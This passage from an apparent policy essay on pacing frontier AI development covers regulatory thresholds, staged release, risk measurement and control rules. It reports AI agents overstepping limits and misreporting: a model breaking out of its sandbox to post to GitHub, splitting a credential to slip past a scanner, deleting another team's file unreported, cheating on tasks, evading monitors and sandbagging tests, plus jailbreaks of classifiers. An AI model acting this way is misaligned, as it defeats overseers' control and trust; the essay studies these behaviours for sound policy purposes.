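The delay is also small compared with the acceleration. Suppose Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate. Even if the postponement stopped all of its research for six weeks, which it doesn't, the company would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 21 months.

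OpenAI has given its highest rating for hacking ability, Critical, to both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The safeguards' clearest effect on research was that computing shifted from Astra to other models after OpenAI tightened security in August. The safeguards changed how the company worked on its most capable models and may well have made that work safer, but they didn't stop it from going on to build GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the same dangerous ability.

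In all three cases, the companies had or could build safeguards that let development continue. The commitments would be harder to keep if a required safeguard would take years to build or might be impossible, and Anthropic rewrote its policy before it faced such a case.

### Putting thresholds into law

A law could remove the excuse that competitors aren't doing the same, at least within one country, and a company can't rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. Amodei's proposals have become stricter over 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June he wanted mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. In October, Anthropic showed lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government block the release of models that pose an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or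 causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026).

His November proposals would cover training as well as release. According to Parekh's summary, a company would have to assess the risks whenever it started training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside testers could block internal training. Above certain capability thresholds, a company couldn't train or release a model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

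This would restore something like Anthropic's original promise and apply it to every leading US developer. The November rule also seems to put the burden of proof on the company, which would have to wait if it couldn't show enough improvement in safety. Under the October draft, the government would need evidence that a particular model was about to cause a disaster, which it might not get until very late.

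Someone would have to decide what counts as a matching improvement. Capability and safety aren't measured in the same units, so if a new model is twice as good at hacking, it isn't obvious how much better its safeguards should be or how to measure the improvement. A law that requires specific safeguards would be easier to enforce but could soon be out of date. If the law required a "strong argument" instead, regulators would face the same ambiguous evidence that frustrated Anthropic.

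In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) raises a more basic objection. He thinks Amodei has to assume that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, and he considers even the best practices at Anthropic "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a threshold based on what the leading company can currently do would approve dangerous models, while one based on what safety requires might halt development, which Amodei opposes.

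They agree about much of the legal design. Both would have federal law mainly set minimum standards, leaving states free to pass stricter rules. Both would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the law. This liability would give a company some reason to delay a model that had passed every official test but still worried its own staff.

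The law would also need to define which companies it covers. An earlier framework from Anthropic would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder. These criteria would exempt small companies but could miss a dangerous model that was cheap to build. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would fall below the compute threshold. Anthropic expects dangerous models to require less compute over time, so it proposes reviewing the criteria at least once a year and eventually replacing them with capability tests.

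Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company hopes to start training its next generation of models that same month.

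## Staged release and limits on rollout

In a staged release, a company gives a few people access to a new model first and then widens access in steps, reviewing what happened at each step before taking the next. A company with a dangerous model can use this as a middle course between withholding it and releasing it to everyone.

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to mass-produce spam and fake news. The company published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. By then, two computer science graduates had posted their own replica. According to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, holding GPT-2 back often looked as much like publicity as caution. Anyone could download each version, so OpenAI could not withdraw one that caused trouble. The leading American companies now usually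 run their best models for customers on servers they control, so they can narrow access as well as widen it.

### From research to the public

A new model usually goes first to the researchers who build it, then to other staff, then to selected partners and finally to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes safeguards for research, staff use and outside release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from one of these stages to the next, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

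Before employees use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees can then use it with access to the internet and company systems. Before public release, OpenAI examines the alerts from this internal use, and outsiders test the most capable models and their protections against misuse. The company says it held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards.

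Each step allows different limits:

| Step | Who has access | Limits a company can set |
|---|---|---|
| Research | The team developing the model | No live internet access; isolated computers; automatic pauses |
| Staff use | Some or all employees | Number of employees; access to tools and company systems |
| Selected partners | Vetted organizations | Number of organizations; permitted tasks, such as defensive security |
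| Public | Any customer | Blocked topics; number of requests; fallback to a weaker model |

A limit on requests slows down anyone who needs many attempts. If each account is limited to 100 requests a day, someone who wants to search 10,000 programs for flaws, at one request each, needs 100 days. With 100 accounts, though, the search takes one day. The limit also hardly affects someone who needs only one dangerous answer.

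OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited internal release that revealed misbehavior earlier tests had missed. The company had given some staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, an internal chat service. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. In another case, it split a login credential into two pieces to get it past a security scanner.

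OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of a model's actions. When it then replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity, so it restored limited access.

Limited access made the problem much easier to fix, though OpenAI couldn't undo everything. It quickly closed the GitHub post, which described a better way to train a small language model, but other people had already read it and used the method in a series of record-setting entries to a public competition.

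### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, to a group of organizations so they could find and fix flaws in their software. The program, Project Glasswing, included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and roughly 40 organizations that build or maintain critical software, according to Fortune (2026). On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 partners to the existing 50 or so. It estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

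The restriction was meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many competitors would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, so the slow part was now checking, reporting and fixing them. Anthropic also thought hundreds of thousands of organizations would probably need the best available tools. If Glasswing kept growing fourfold every eight weeks, it would take about nine months to go from 200 organizations to 200,000, and several competitors might have caught up by then.

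A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with Mythos-level capabilities, to the general public. Classifiers check each request, and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers any that concern hacking, biology or chemistry, or that look like attempts to copy the model through distillation. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions and that it tells users when it does. Vetted organizations could use the same underlying model without the hacking restrictions, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, also remained limited to a small set of vetted organizations.

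A fallback to a weaker model lets a company release most of a new model's abilities immediately and hold back only the dangerous ones. It works less well when the same ability is both useful and dangerous. For example, a request to find flaws in a program could come from its owner or from a thief. Anthropic deliberately made its classifiers too strict, so they also block some harmless work. It sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model and planned to give selected researchers fuller access.

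On June 2, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. Only a week later, on June 9, it called its own safeguards robust enough. It had some evidence for this, since outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for a whole class of harmful tasks, and had found none. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief test.

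### When the government sets the stage

Fable 5 was on the market for three days. On June 12, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

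Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that much weaker models could write the same code. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming work more often. Some US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved their access on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

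If Anthropic's account of the flaw is right, the 19-day suspension prevented very little harm. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but its complaint about the process doesn't depend on how serious the flaw was. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company said applying the same standard to every developer would effectively halt new releases, since all their safeguards have some narrow weakness.

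Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for scoring jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score higher if it let attackers do more than they could with existing tools, worked for more kinds of attack, took less effort to use, or was easier to find. With an agreed scale, a government could decide in advance which scores justify narrowing access. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants regulators to be able to block or reverse a release that fails testing, a power he compares to aviation safety rules. He also wants protections against political favoritism.

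Before the public launch of GPT-5.6, the White House asked OpenAI to start with a small group of partners, the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The restricted preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them, whereas OpenAI said only that it had told the government they were participating. OpenAI also said that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

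The White House later cleared a wider launch for July 9 (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). Notebookcheck confirmed that the model became generally available. The preview therefore lasted about 13 days, long enough for some extra testing but probably too short for partners to fix many of the flaws they found.

Restricting one company's model also achieves less once other models can do the same things. Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back* reports that a Chinese model matched a leading American one on important hacking benchmarks just as the government lifted its controls on Fable 5.

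### How a cap could rise with evidence

A company could decide how far to widen access by counting how often things go wrong. Suppose people use a model n times, each use has the same probability p of causing an incident, and the uses are independent. The chance of seeing no incidents is (1 − p)^n. The highest value of p that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

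If a company sees no incidents in n uses, and n is large, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 30,000 uses without an incident, the company can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000.

The bound also gives a size for the next stage. Suppose the company will tolerate an average of m incidents in that stage, even if the true rate is as high as the bound. The next stage can then have N uses, where N × 3/n = m, so

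N = m × n/3

If the company tolerates one incident, it can allow only 10,000 more uses after the first 30,000 clean ones. If those are also clean, the total is 40,000, and the company can allow about 13,300 more in the next stage. Access grows slowly at first and faster as clean uses accumulate.

| Tolerated incidents per stage | Next stage after 30,000 clean uses | Further stages to reach a billion clean uses | Time if each stage takes 30 days |
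|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 uses | 37 | 3 years |
| 3 | 30,000 uses | 16 | 16 months |
| 30 | 300,000 uses | 5 | 5 months |

100 million people reach a billion uses after ten each, so the length of a staged release depends mostly on how long the company waits for harm to come to light. A customer might report a deleted file within minutes, but a bank might not notice a break-in for weeks. Anthropic keeps records of all use of its Mythos-class models for 30 days, so it could have trouble tracing an incident discovered after that.

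The same rule can tighten access. One incident in 30,000 uses raises the upper bound on the incident rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, which shrinks the next stage by more than a third. If the company tolerates three incidents, the next stage falls from 30,000 uses to about 19,000.

### Where the calculation fails

The formula holds only if future users behave like past ones. Twenty vetted companies have little reason to misuse a model, so their clean record is almost no evidence of what criminals would do with it. Criminals also adapt, so the incident rate might be close to zero until someone posts a working jailbreak online. If 1 in 1,000 of the next day's 10 million uses exploited it, there would be 10,000 incidents, ten times as many as a rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce.

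Paying people to attack the model before release helps because they behave more like criminals than ordinary customers do. But they have limited time and may not think of every technique. Testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The government still learned of the Amazon researchers' bypass within three days of launch, though Anthropic considers that bypass minor.

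The uses also aren't independent, because people at the same company probably do similar work with similar software. A standard correction divides the number of uses by 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of uses per company and ρ is the correlation between uses at the same company. If 20 companies use a model 1,500 times each and ρ is only 0.01, the 30,000 uses are equivalent to about 1,900 independent ones, so the upper bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 600.

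It also isn't always clear what to count as one use. OpenAI's long-running model took many steps that each looked acceptable but led to something its users would not have approved. Counting every step as a use without problems would produce a high count and miss what went wrong. Counting whole tasks would be better, but a task that lasts several days produces very little evidence per month.

This method works worst for catastrophes. If a single incident could kill a million people, a company might tolerate an average of only 0.001 incidents in the next stage. After 30,000 uses without an incident, the formula would allow ten more uses. To establish a rate below one in a billion, the company would need three billion uses without an incident, each of which would expose the public to the danger.

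Counting incidents is most useful for frequent harms that people can repair, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files. A record with no incidents is only weak evidence that a model won't contribute to a pandemic or escape its developer's control, so the company needs other evidence before it widens access at all.

### Taxing deployment to slow job losses

Release stages limit who can use a model, but a government could also slow its spread by making it more expensive. Calero's proposed tax to limit job losses would rise with a model's capability, on the assumption that more capable systems are more likely to replace workers than to help them. A flat tax would raise the price of every model, including ones that mostly make workers more productive.

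He isn't sure that assumption is right, so the tax would depend on what happens in the economy. If job losses followed the total amount of AI use instead of model capability, a flat tax would be better, and if AI displaced few workers, there would be no need for a tax. Officials would also have to rank models by capability, which is difficult. The computing used per request is an imperfect guide because a small, efficient model may be more capable than a large, old one.

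Open-weight models limit how high the tax can go, since a company can avoid it by running one on its own computers. Suppose a taxed model costs $10 per task and an open-weight model costs $8, but the taxed model's work is worth $5 more. The taxed model is $3 better before tax, so a tax above 30% would make the company switch. As open-weight models improve, the highest workable tax falls. If they become good enough to replace workers, the tax can't prevent much displacement.

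Amodei would instead slow job losses with incentives for employers to keep their workers, along with insurance for people who have to take lower-paying jobs. The incentives would still apply if an employer switched to an open-weight model. But they would cost the government money, while Calero's tax would raise money just as revenue from wage taxes might be falling.

Staged release and limits on rollout do little to reduce catastrophic risk. Calero thinks this risk comes mainly from how capable models are, and much less from how widely people use them.

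### What release limits leave untouched

Limits on public release don't cover internal deployment, so they have no direct effect on what a model does inside the company. Nolan reports that one of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI's long-running model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős while it was still internal.

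Holding a model back could even speed up research for a while, because chips that aren't serving customers can run experiments instead. The extra computing probably matters more than the lost revenue over a few weeks, but less over several years.

Release limits slow trailing developers more than the leader, because they make distillation harder. They may therefore widen the leader's advantage while its own research continues at full speed. Anthropic's pause on general releases in late 2026 restricts customers, and only a separate 14-day waiting period directly limits the company's use of new models in research.

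The June order against Anthropic restricted use inside the company, because export controls apply to people by nationality. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees, but not its American ones, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI's November reviews limit internal use more deliberately, but the review for staff use applies when a model leaves the research environment, so the reviews don't necessarily stop researchers inside that environment from using the model to develop its successor.

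## Setting the speed from measured risk

Whoever uses these tools has to choose a setting, such as how fast a compute ceiling rises or how long a waiting period lasts. Many proposals specify a number to be revised later. Officials could instead adjust the setting as risk changes, much as a thermostat adjusts a boiler. A thermostat needs a measurement of the room's temperature, a target, and a rule for turning the boiler up or down. There is also a delay while the room warms up. Engineers call this a control problem, and even a sensible rule can fail if the measurement is bad or the delay is long.

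### What to measure

A capability index combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The AI Futures Project suggests using Epoch AI's index, perhaps narrowed to risky abilities such as automating AI research, with some private tests to make it harder to game. An index is easy to update and shows how fast AI is improving, but it doesn't measure safeguards. Two models with the same score face the same limit even if one is much better protected, so a company can't get a looser limit by making its models safer.

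Tests for specific dangerous abilities, such as hacking, are closer to the harm. But they measure what a model can do, which may differ from what it will do, and they can measure ability inaccurately. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 frontier models 23 hacking tasks and audited every attempt. Under normal instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but some passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions. They solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. A regulator who relied on the pass rate would have overestimated the models' ability by more than half.

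Officials could also measure how often models misbehave. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache. The agent deleted a file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

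GPT-6.2 Astra also has OpenAI's highest danger rating for hacking. If officials set the speed by cheating rates alone, the company with one of the most dangerous models could go fastest. The rate also doesn't account for how much people use a model. Ten million runs at a 0.8% rate would include 80,000 with cheating, more than the roughly 63,000 in 100,000 runs at 62.8%.

Rates like these depend heavily on who does the audit. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts. He notes that the US standards agency NIST had found it in 0.3% of logs from the same hacking benchmark, and that another audit found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. The audits covered different models and didn't all count the same thing, but measured risk could rise sharply just because an auditor checked more thoroughly.

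Tests of single agents also don't show how agents behave in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. When the record of teammates' work was empty, 33% of agents cheated, compared with 94% after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents who saw it still cheated. AI companies increasingly run agents in teams, so a rate measured on agents working alone could be far too low.

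Officials could look at real use instead. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring and of agents misrepresenting their success, each in about 2% of sessions. This is better evidence of how agents behave at work, but officials get it only after people have started using the agents. The collection *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 25 cases in which agents both exceeded their authority and deceived someone, and none in which an agent effectively disabled monitors or erased the evidence. It deliberately leaves out many cheating attempts, so it shows what agents can do but not how often they do it.

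Of these measurements, only expert probability estimates are meant to cover everything, including safeguards and how well a company would respond to a warning. But the experts disagree enormously. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a study of experts and forecasters in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates of extreme AI risks differed by a factor of about 100.

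The AI Futures Project proposes giving several outside assessors employee-level access to each company and taking a weighted average of their risk estimates. When their estimates differ widely, the kind of average matters. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. The ordinary average is 0.37%, while the geometric average (the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together) is 0.1%. Under a ceiling of 0.3%, the company would fail if the ordinary average were used and pass if the geometric average were used.

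Calero doesn't think any single measurement can reliably detect runaway AI-driven research. He would combine several, including how much AI multiplies researchers' productivity, the share of computing that goes to AI doing research inside a company, and the growth of a capability index.

### Delay and overshoot

Slowing AI development too late is much worse than turning off a boiler too late. An overheated room cools down once the boiler is off, but AI capabilities don't fall in the same way when development slows, because researchers remember what they have learned and the model still exists.

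Suppose some measure of dangerous capability doubles every D months, and officials need d months to notice that it has reached a threshold and stop it. By then it has grown by a factor of

2^(d/D)

If measured risk doubles every four months and the response takes two months, risk reaches 2^(2/4), or about 1.4, times the threshold before the response takes effect. If AI speeds up its own development and the doubling time falls to two months, risk reaches twice the threshold in the same period.

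| Total delay | Overshoot if capability doubles every 4 months | Overshoot if it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.1x | 1.2x |
| 2 months | 1.4x | 2x |
| 6 months | 2.8x | 8x |
| 12 months | 8x | 64x |

The total delay includes running the tests, agreeing on what they mean, issuing an order and waiting for it to affect the next model. METR's examination of Anthropic took 11 weeks, which alone would allow an overshoot of about 1.5 at the slower doubling rate. A cap on research computing may take a year to affect a company's models. Agreement can also be slow. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing would be good once AI can fully automate software engineering, but warns that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached this point, it may have passed more dangerous points.

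Officials can allow for the delay by acting early. With a two-month delay and a four-month doubling time, they would need to act at about 71% of the threshold. The safety margin in Anthropic's first scaling policy had the same purpose. But if the doubling time fell to two months, officials would need to act at 50%, and they may not know that it has fallen until they have missed the right moment.

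Limiting the speed itself is safer. If officials need two months to respond and can tolerate an overshoot of 10%, capability must take at least about 14.5 months to double. Calero likewise wants growth to be slow enough for tests to catch dangerous capabilities as they emerge. A government that halved its response time could safely let development go twice as fast, so companies that want to move quickly have a reason to want competent regulators.

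### Rules for changing the speed

The simplest rule is a step, under which companies go at full speed until they reach a threshold and then stop or slow down sharply. Everyone knows in advance what will happen, but a small measurement error near the threshold can make the difference between full speed and a halt. A company just below the threshold will therefore argue over every test result.

A proportional rule slows development gradually as danger approaches the limit. For example, if m is the measured danger and M is the limit, officials could allow

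permitted growth rate = full growth rate × (1 − m/M)

Growth would run at half its full rate when measured risk was at half the limit, and at a tenth of its full rate when risk was at 90% of the limit. A measurement error of a few percent would then change the speed by only a few percentage points.

This rule also works much better when measurements are delayed. Suppose officials use measurements that are two months old and danger doubles every four months at full speed. Danger then approaches the limit without crossing it. If the doubling time is two months, danger overshoots the limit by about 7%, compared with 100% under the step rule. But the rule slows companies down long before they reach the limit. With the four-month doubling time, going from 50% to 90% of the limit would take about nine months, instead of less than three and a half at full speed.

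It also assumes that officials can produce whatever speed the formula requires, which is doubtful. If better algorithms don't depend on larger training runs, freezing the size of those runs might still leave progress at 59% of its normal speed. Officials who needed a tenth of normal speed would also have to limit research computing or the use of new models.

Under another rule, a company gets a fixed quota that rises only after its safety case is approved. Calero's yearly ceiling on research computing would work this way. Carlsmith thinks that AI safety cases should be at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and that it should be illegal for a company to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear standards.

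Under this rule, delays by officials slow development, whereas under a step rule they let it go too far. Suppose each approval raises the quota by 50%, a review takes six months, and a company can have only one application under review at a time. Its research computing then can't grow more than 2.25-fold in a year, however optimistic its safety cases are. But an understaffed regulator could accidentally turn the quota into a halt, and a regulator under pressure could approve weak safety cases to prevent that.

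An automatic brake avoids waiting for officials to agree. Calero suggests circuit-breakers that trip when a measurement crosses a set level, or a planned path of restrictions that takes effect unless officials override it. However, automatic action makes false alarms more harmful. If officials test every month and each test has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm, there is a 46% chance of at least one in a year. Requiring two alarms in a row reduces that to less than 3% but adds a month's delay, during which capability grows by 19% if it doubles every four months.

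Officials need to be able to override the limit because some alarms will be false. But if they can lift it quietly, companies will focus on persuading them to do so. A sensible design would let officials tighten the limit at once but require a public explanation, and perhaps a second agency's agreement, before they loosen it.

### A ceiling on estimated risk

The AI Futures Project thinks the ideal system would directly cap each company's estimated chance of causing an existential catastrophe. In the group's example, AI developed at full speed would take 18 months to go from automating coding to outperforming top experts. The group supposes that this pace carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce the chance to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. With three leading companies, the 40% works out to about 1% per company per month.

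If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for t months is 0.99^(3t), so the total risk is

1 − 0.99^(3t)

This reaches 40% after about 17 months.

A 1% risk of disaster per month is very high by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project compares it with aviation, where the US regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. A 1% monthly risk is about 14,000 times that rate when spread over the hours in a month, and the disaster would be far worse than a plane crash. The group defends 1% only as an improvement on developing AI at full speed. It also thinks companies might find even that level extremely difficult to achieve, because they would need plans for events such as a training run that produces a much more capable model than expected.

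A monthly ceiling doesn't limit the total risk. If companies use their full allowance, the chance of catastrophe keeps rising toward 100% for as long as the policy lasts. To keep the total at 40%, the ceiling has to be lower for a longer period:

| Length of period | Total risk at 1% per company per month | Monthly ceiling that keeps the total at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 17 months | 40% | 1% |
| 3 years | 66% | 0.47% |
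| 5 years | 84% | 0.28% |
| 10 years | 97% | 0.14% |

This is a problem for a policy meant to gain time. A government that stretched development from 17 months to five years and kept the same monthly ceiling could more than double the total permitted risk. Adding companies would also raise the total, and six would reach 40% in about eight and a half months.

If nobody knows how long the period will last, the ceiling has to keep falling, and fall fast enough. A ceiling that starts at 1% and drops by 6% of its current value each month would keep the total risk just under 40% forever. If the ceiling were instead 1% in the first month, half of that in the second, a third in the third and so on, the total risk would still approach 100%, because the monthly ceilings add up without limit.

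The government could also give each company a fixed total amount of risk and subtract each month's estimate from it. A company that took large risks early would have to be much safer later, when danger is likely to be greatest. The AI Futures Project points out that early months should be safer than average, so it would set the monthly maximum above 1%. A fixed total would make a higher maximum less dangerous, since a company couldn't reach it every month.

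A risk ceiling rewards some precautions that other limits don't. A company could stay below the ceiling by using a method that is ten times less efficient but easier to monitor, or by withdrawing a model it had caught trying to pass its own goals to its successor. It could also go faster when it had strong evidence of safety. But because assessors look at the near future, a company has little reason to invest in safety research that might take years to work. Assessors might also ignore the risk that someone steals a model and uses it elsewhere.

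### Quotas and taxes under uncertainty

The earlier comparison between a compute ceiling and a tax depended on whether harm rises suddenly or smoothly. This idea comes from the economist Weitzman (1974), who asked in *Prices vs. Quantities* whether officials should set the amount of something, such as clean air, or set a price and let producers choose the amount. For AI, the equivalent of clean air is restraint, which prevents harm but requires companies to give up progress.

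Officials have to choose before they know the cost. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price (or tax) over a quantity (or quota) is

Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²)

Here σ² is the uncertainty about the cost of a little more restraint, and C″ is how quickly that cost rises as restraint increases. B″ is how quickly the benefit of a little more restraint changes as restraint increases, and it is negative because that benefit falls. A tax is better when Δ is positive, and a quota is better when Δ is negative.

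Suppose σ² = 1, C″ = 1 and B″ = −3. Then Δ = −1, which favors a quota. If the sizes of the two curvatures are swapped, so that C″ = 3 and B″ = −1, Δ is only about 0.11, which favors a tax. Wrongly choosing a tax in the first case therefore does much more harm than wrongly choosing a quota in the second. For this reason, Weitzman thought prices would be a disastrous choice more often than quantities. He gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering to pay for each flight might not bring the right number of planes, so the government would do better to order them.

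Uncertainty about the benefit doesn't appear in the formula, because it makes a tax and a quota worse by the same amount. Disagreement about how dangerous AI is therefore doesn't favor either one. The choice depends on whether a little more progress could suddenly make AI much more dangerous.

Several of Weitzman's assumptions fail for AI. His approximation requires that uncertainty about costs be fairly small and that the cost and benefit curves be smooth near the best outcome. But nobody knows what AI research is worth even to within a factor of two, and the danger may rise abruptly. He also assumes that surprises about costs and benefits are unrelated. Yet if AI suddenly becomes good at automating research, both the benefit and the cost of restraint rise. Weitzman shows that such a correlation favors quotas, since a tax would allow the most research just when it was most dangerous.

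He found that having many independent producers favors a tax, because those with the lowest costs can make most of the adjustment. Only a few companies build frontier models, and they use similar methods, so this advantage is small. The case for trading quotas is weaker too, because *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that fixed quotas can be better than tradable ones when the things being regulated aren't perfect substitutes. That supports Calero's doubts about letting a startup sell its computing allowance to a frontier company.

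Weitzman's model also assumes that officials set a tax or quota once and can't change it for a while. He says that if they could adjust it continuously and companies responded instantly, the choice between the two would no longer matter on these grounds. AI regulators wouldn't be nearly that fast. Baldursson (2004) found that the comparison also changes when decisions are irreversible, as developing a dangerous capability probably is.

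The most serious problem with using quotas for AI is that officials can't set a quota on danger itself. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) describe a similar problem in fishing. A quota fixes the catch but not the number of fish left in the sea, and Weitzman found that taxes work better than quotas if officials don't know how many fish there are. Similarly, a quota on computing doesn't fix capability, because algorithms keep improving. The argument for quotas is strong only if officials keep adjusting them.

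### Quotas that change as officials learn

In a 2024 model by Koh and Sanguanmoo, economists at MIT, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and a company learns which as it develops the technology. A regulator doesn't know what the company will learn or how quickly. Development is irreversible, and the company always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would. The regulator looks for the rule with the best worst-case result.

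That rule sets a hard quota and a fixed fee for taking part, with no tax on development below the quota. If the company stops before the quota, it must have learned something bad enough that the regulator would want to stop too. A tax on each step would make the company's reason for stopping less clear, because it might stop only to avoid the tax. The quota protects against a company that is too optimistic to stop by itself but not optimistic enough to justify the danger to everyone else.

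In one of their examples, the company gains or loses in proportion to how far it develops the technology. If the technology is harmful, the public suffers an additional loss that grows with the square of the level of development. Suppose a beneficial technology is worth 1 per level, a harmful one costs 1 per level, and the additional loss at level 10 is 100. A company that is 51% sure the technology is beneficial will develop it as far as it can. At level 10, the expected result for the public is

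0.51 × 10 − 0.49 × (10 + 100) = −48.8

At level 100, it is about −4,900. The company never has to lie or behave irrationally to cause this disaster.

A tax that rises steadily with development may not help. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's worst case, the company learns nothing for a while. Bad news then becomes possible but doesn't arrive, and each month without a disaster makes the company just confident enough to pay the tax and continue. A record of safe AI releases could have the same effect if the serious dangers appear only at higher capability.

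The quota can change over time. When the regulator also learns, the best rule in the worst case is to expand or contract the quota as the regulator's own beliefs change, regardless of the company's confidence. Embedded evaluators matter a great deal because the quota can be only as good as the regulator's knowledge.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds the possibility of learning by waiting, since some side effects appear only after time has passed, even if nobody develops the technology further. An adaptive speed limit then does best in the worst case. It caps how much the technology can grow in each period, and the cap changes as the regulator learns. Of the rules that do best in the worst case, it is the only one the regulator will always want to keep, in the sense that no replacement would do at least as well in every case the regulator still thinks possible and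 better in some. Anthropic's promise to pause lacked this property, since the company replaced it when keeping it threatened to become too expensive.

They also show that the result holds if safety work can make a harmful technology safe, but doing so gets harder as the technology develops. This matters for AI because the simpler model treats danger as a fact to discover, while much of the danger depends on what safeguards people build.

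Some of their other assumptions fit AI well. Developing a capability is hard to reverse, companies know more than regulators, and part of the harm would fall on other people. But their models have only one company, whereas a real regulator also faces rivals it can't control. They also assume the regulator can see how far the technology has advanced and enforce the limit perfectly. A company with hidden computing power or a secret algorithm could exceed the limit without anyone noticing.

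Preparing for the worst case is also very cautious, and a regulator with good evidence about how companies learn might do better with a different rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a pause now looks premature. Their work supports adjustable limits on speed, but they don't say where the limit should be or who should set it. A government couldn't use their work to decide whether research computing should double or triple next year.

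### Gaming and good behavior under test

A company that wanted to go faster could train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous ability, or to behave well only in situations that look like tests. A model might do the same without anyone intending it, if training rewards good behavior mainly when someone is checking.

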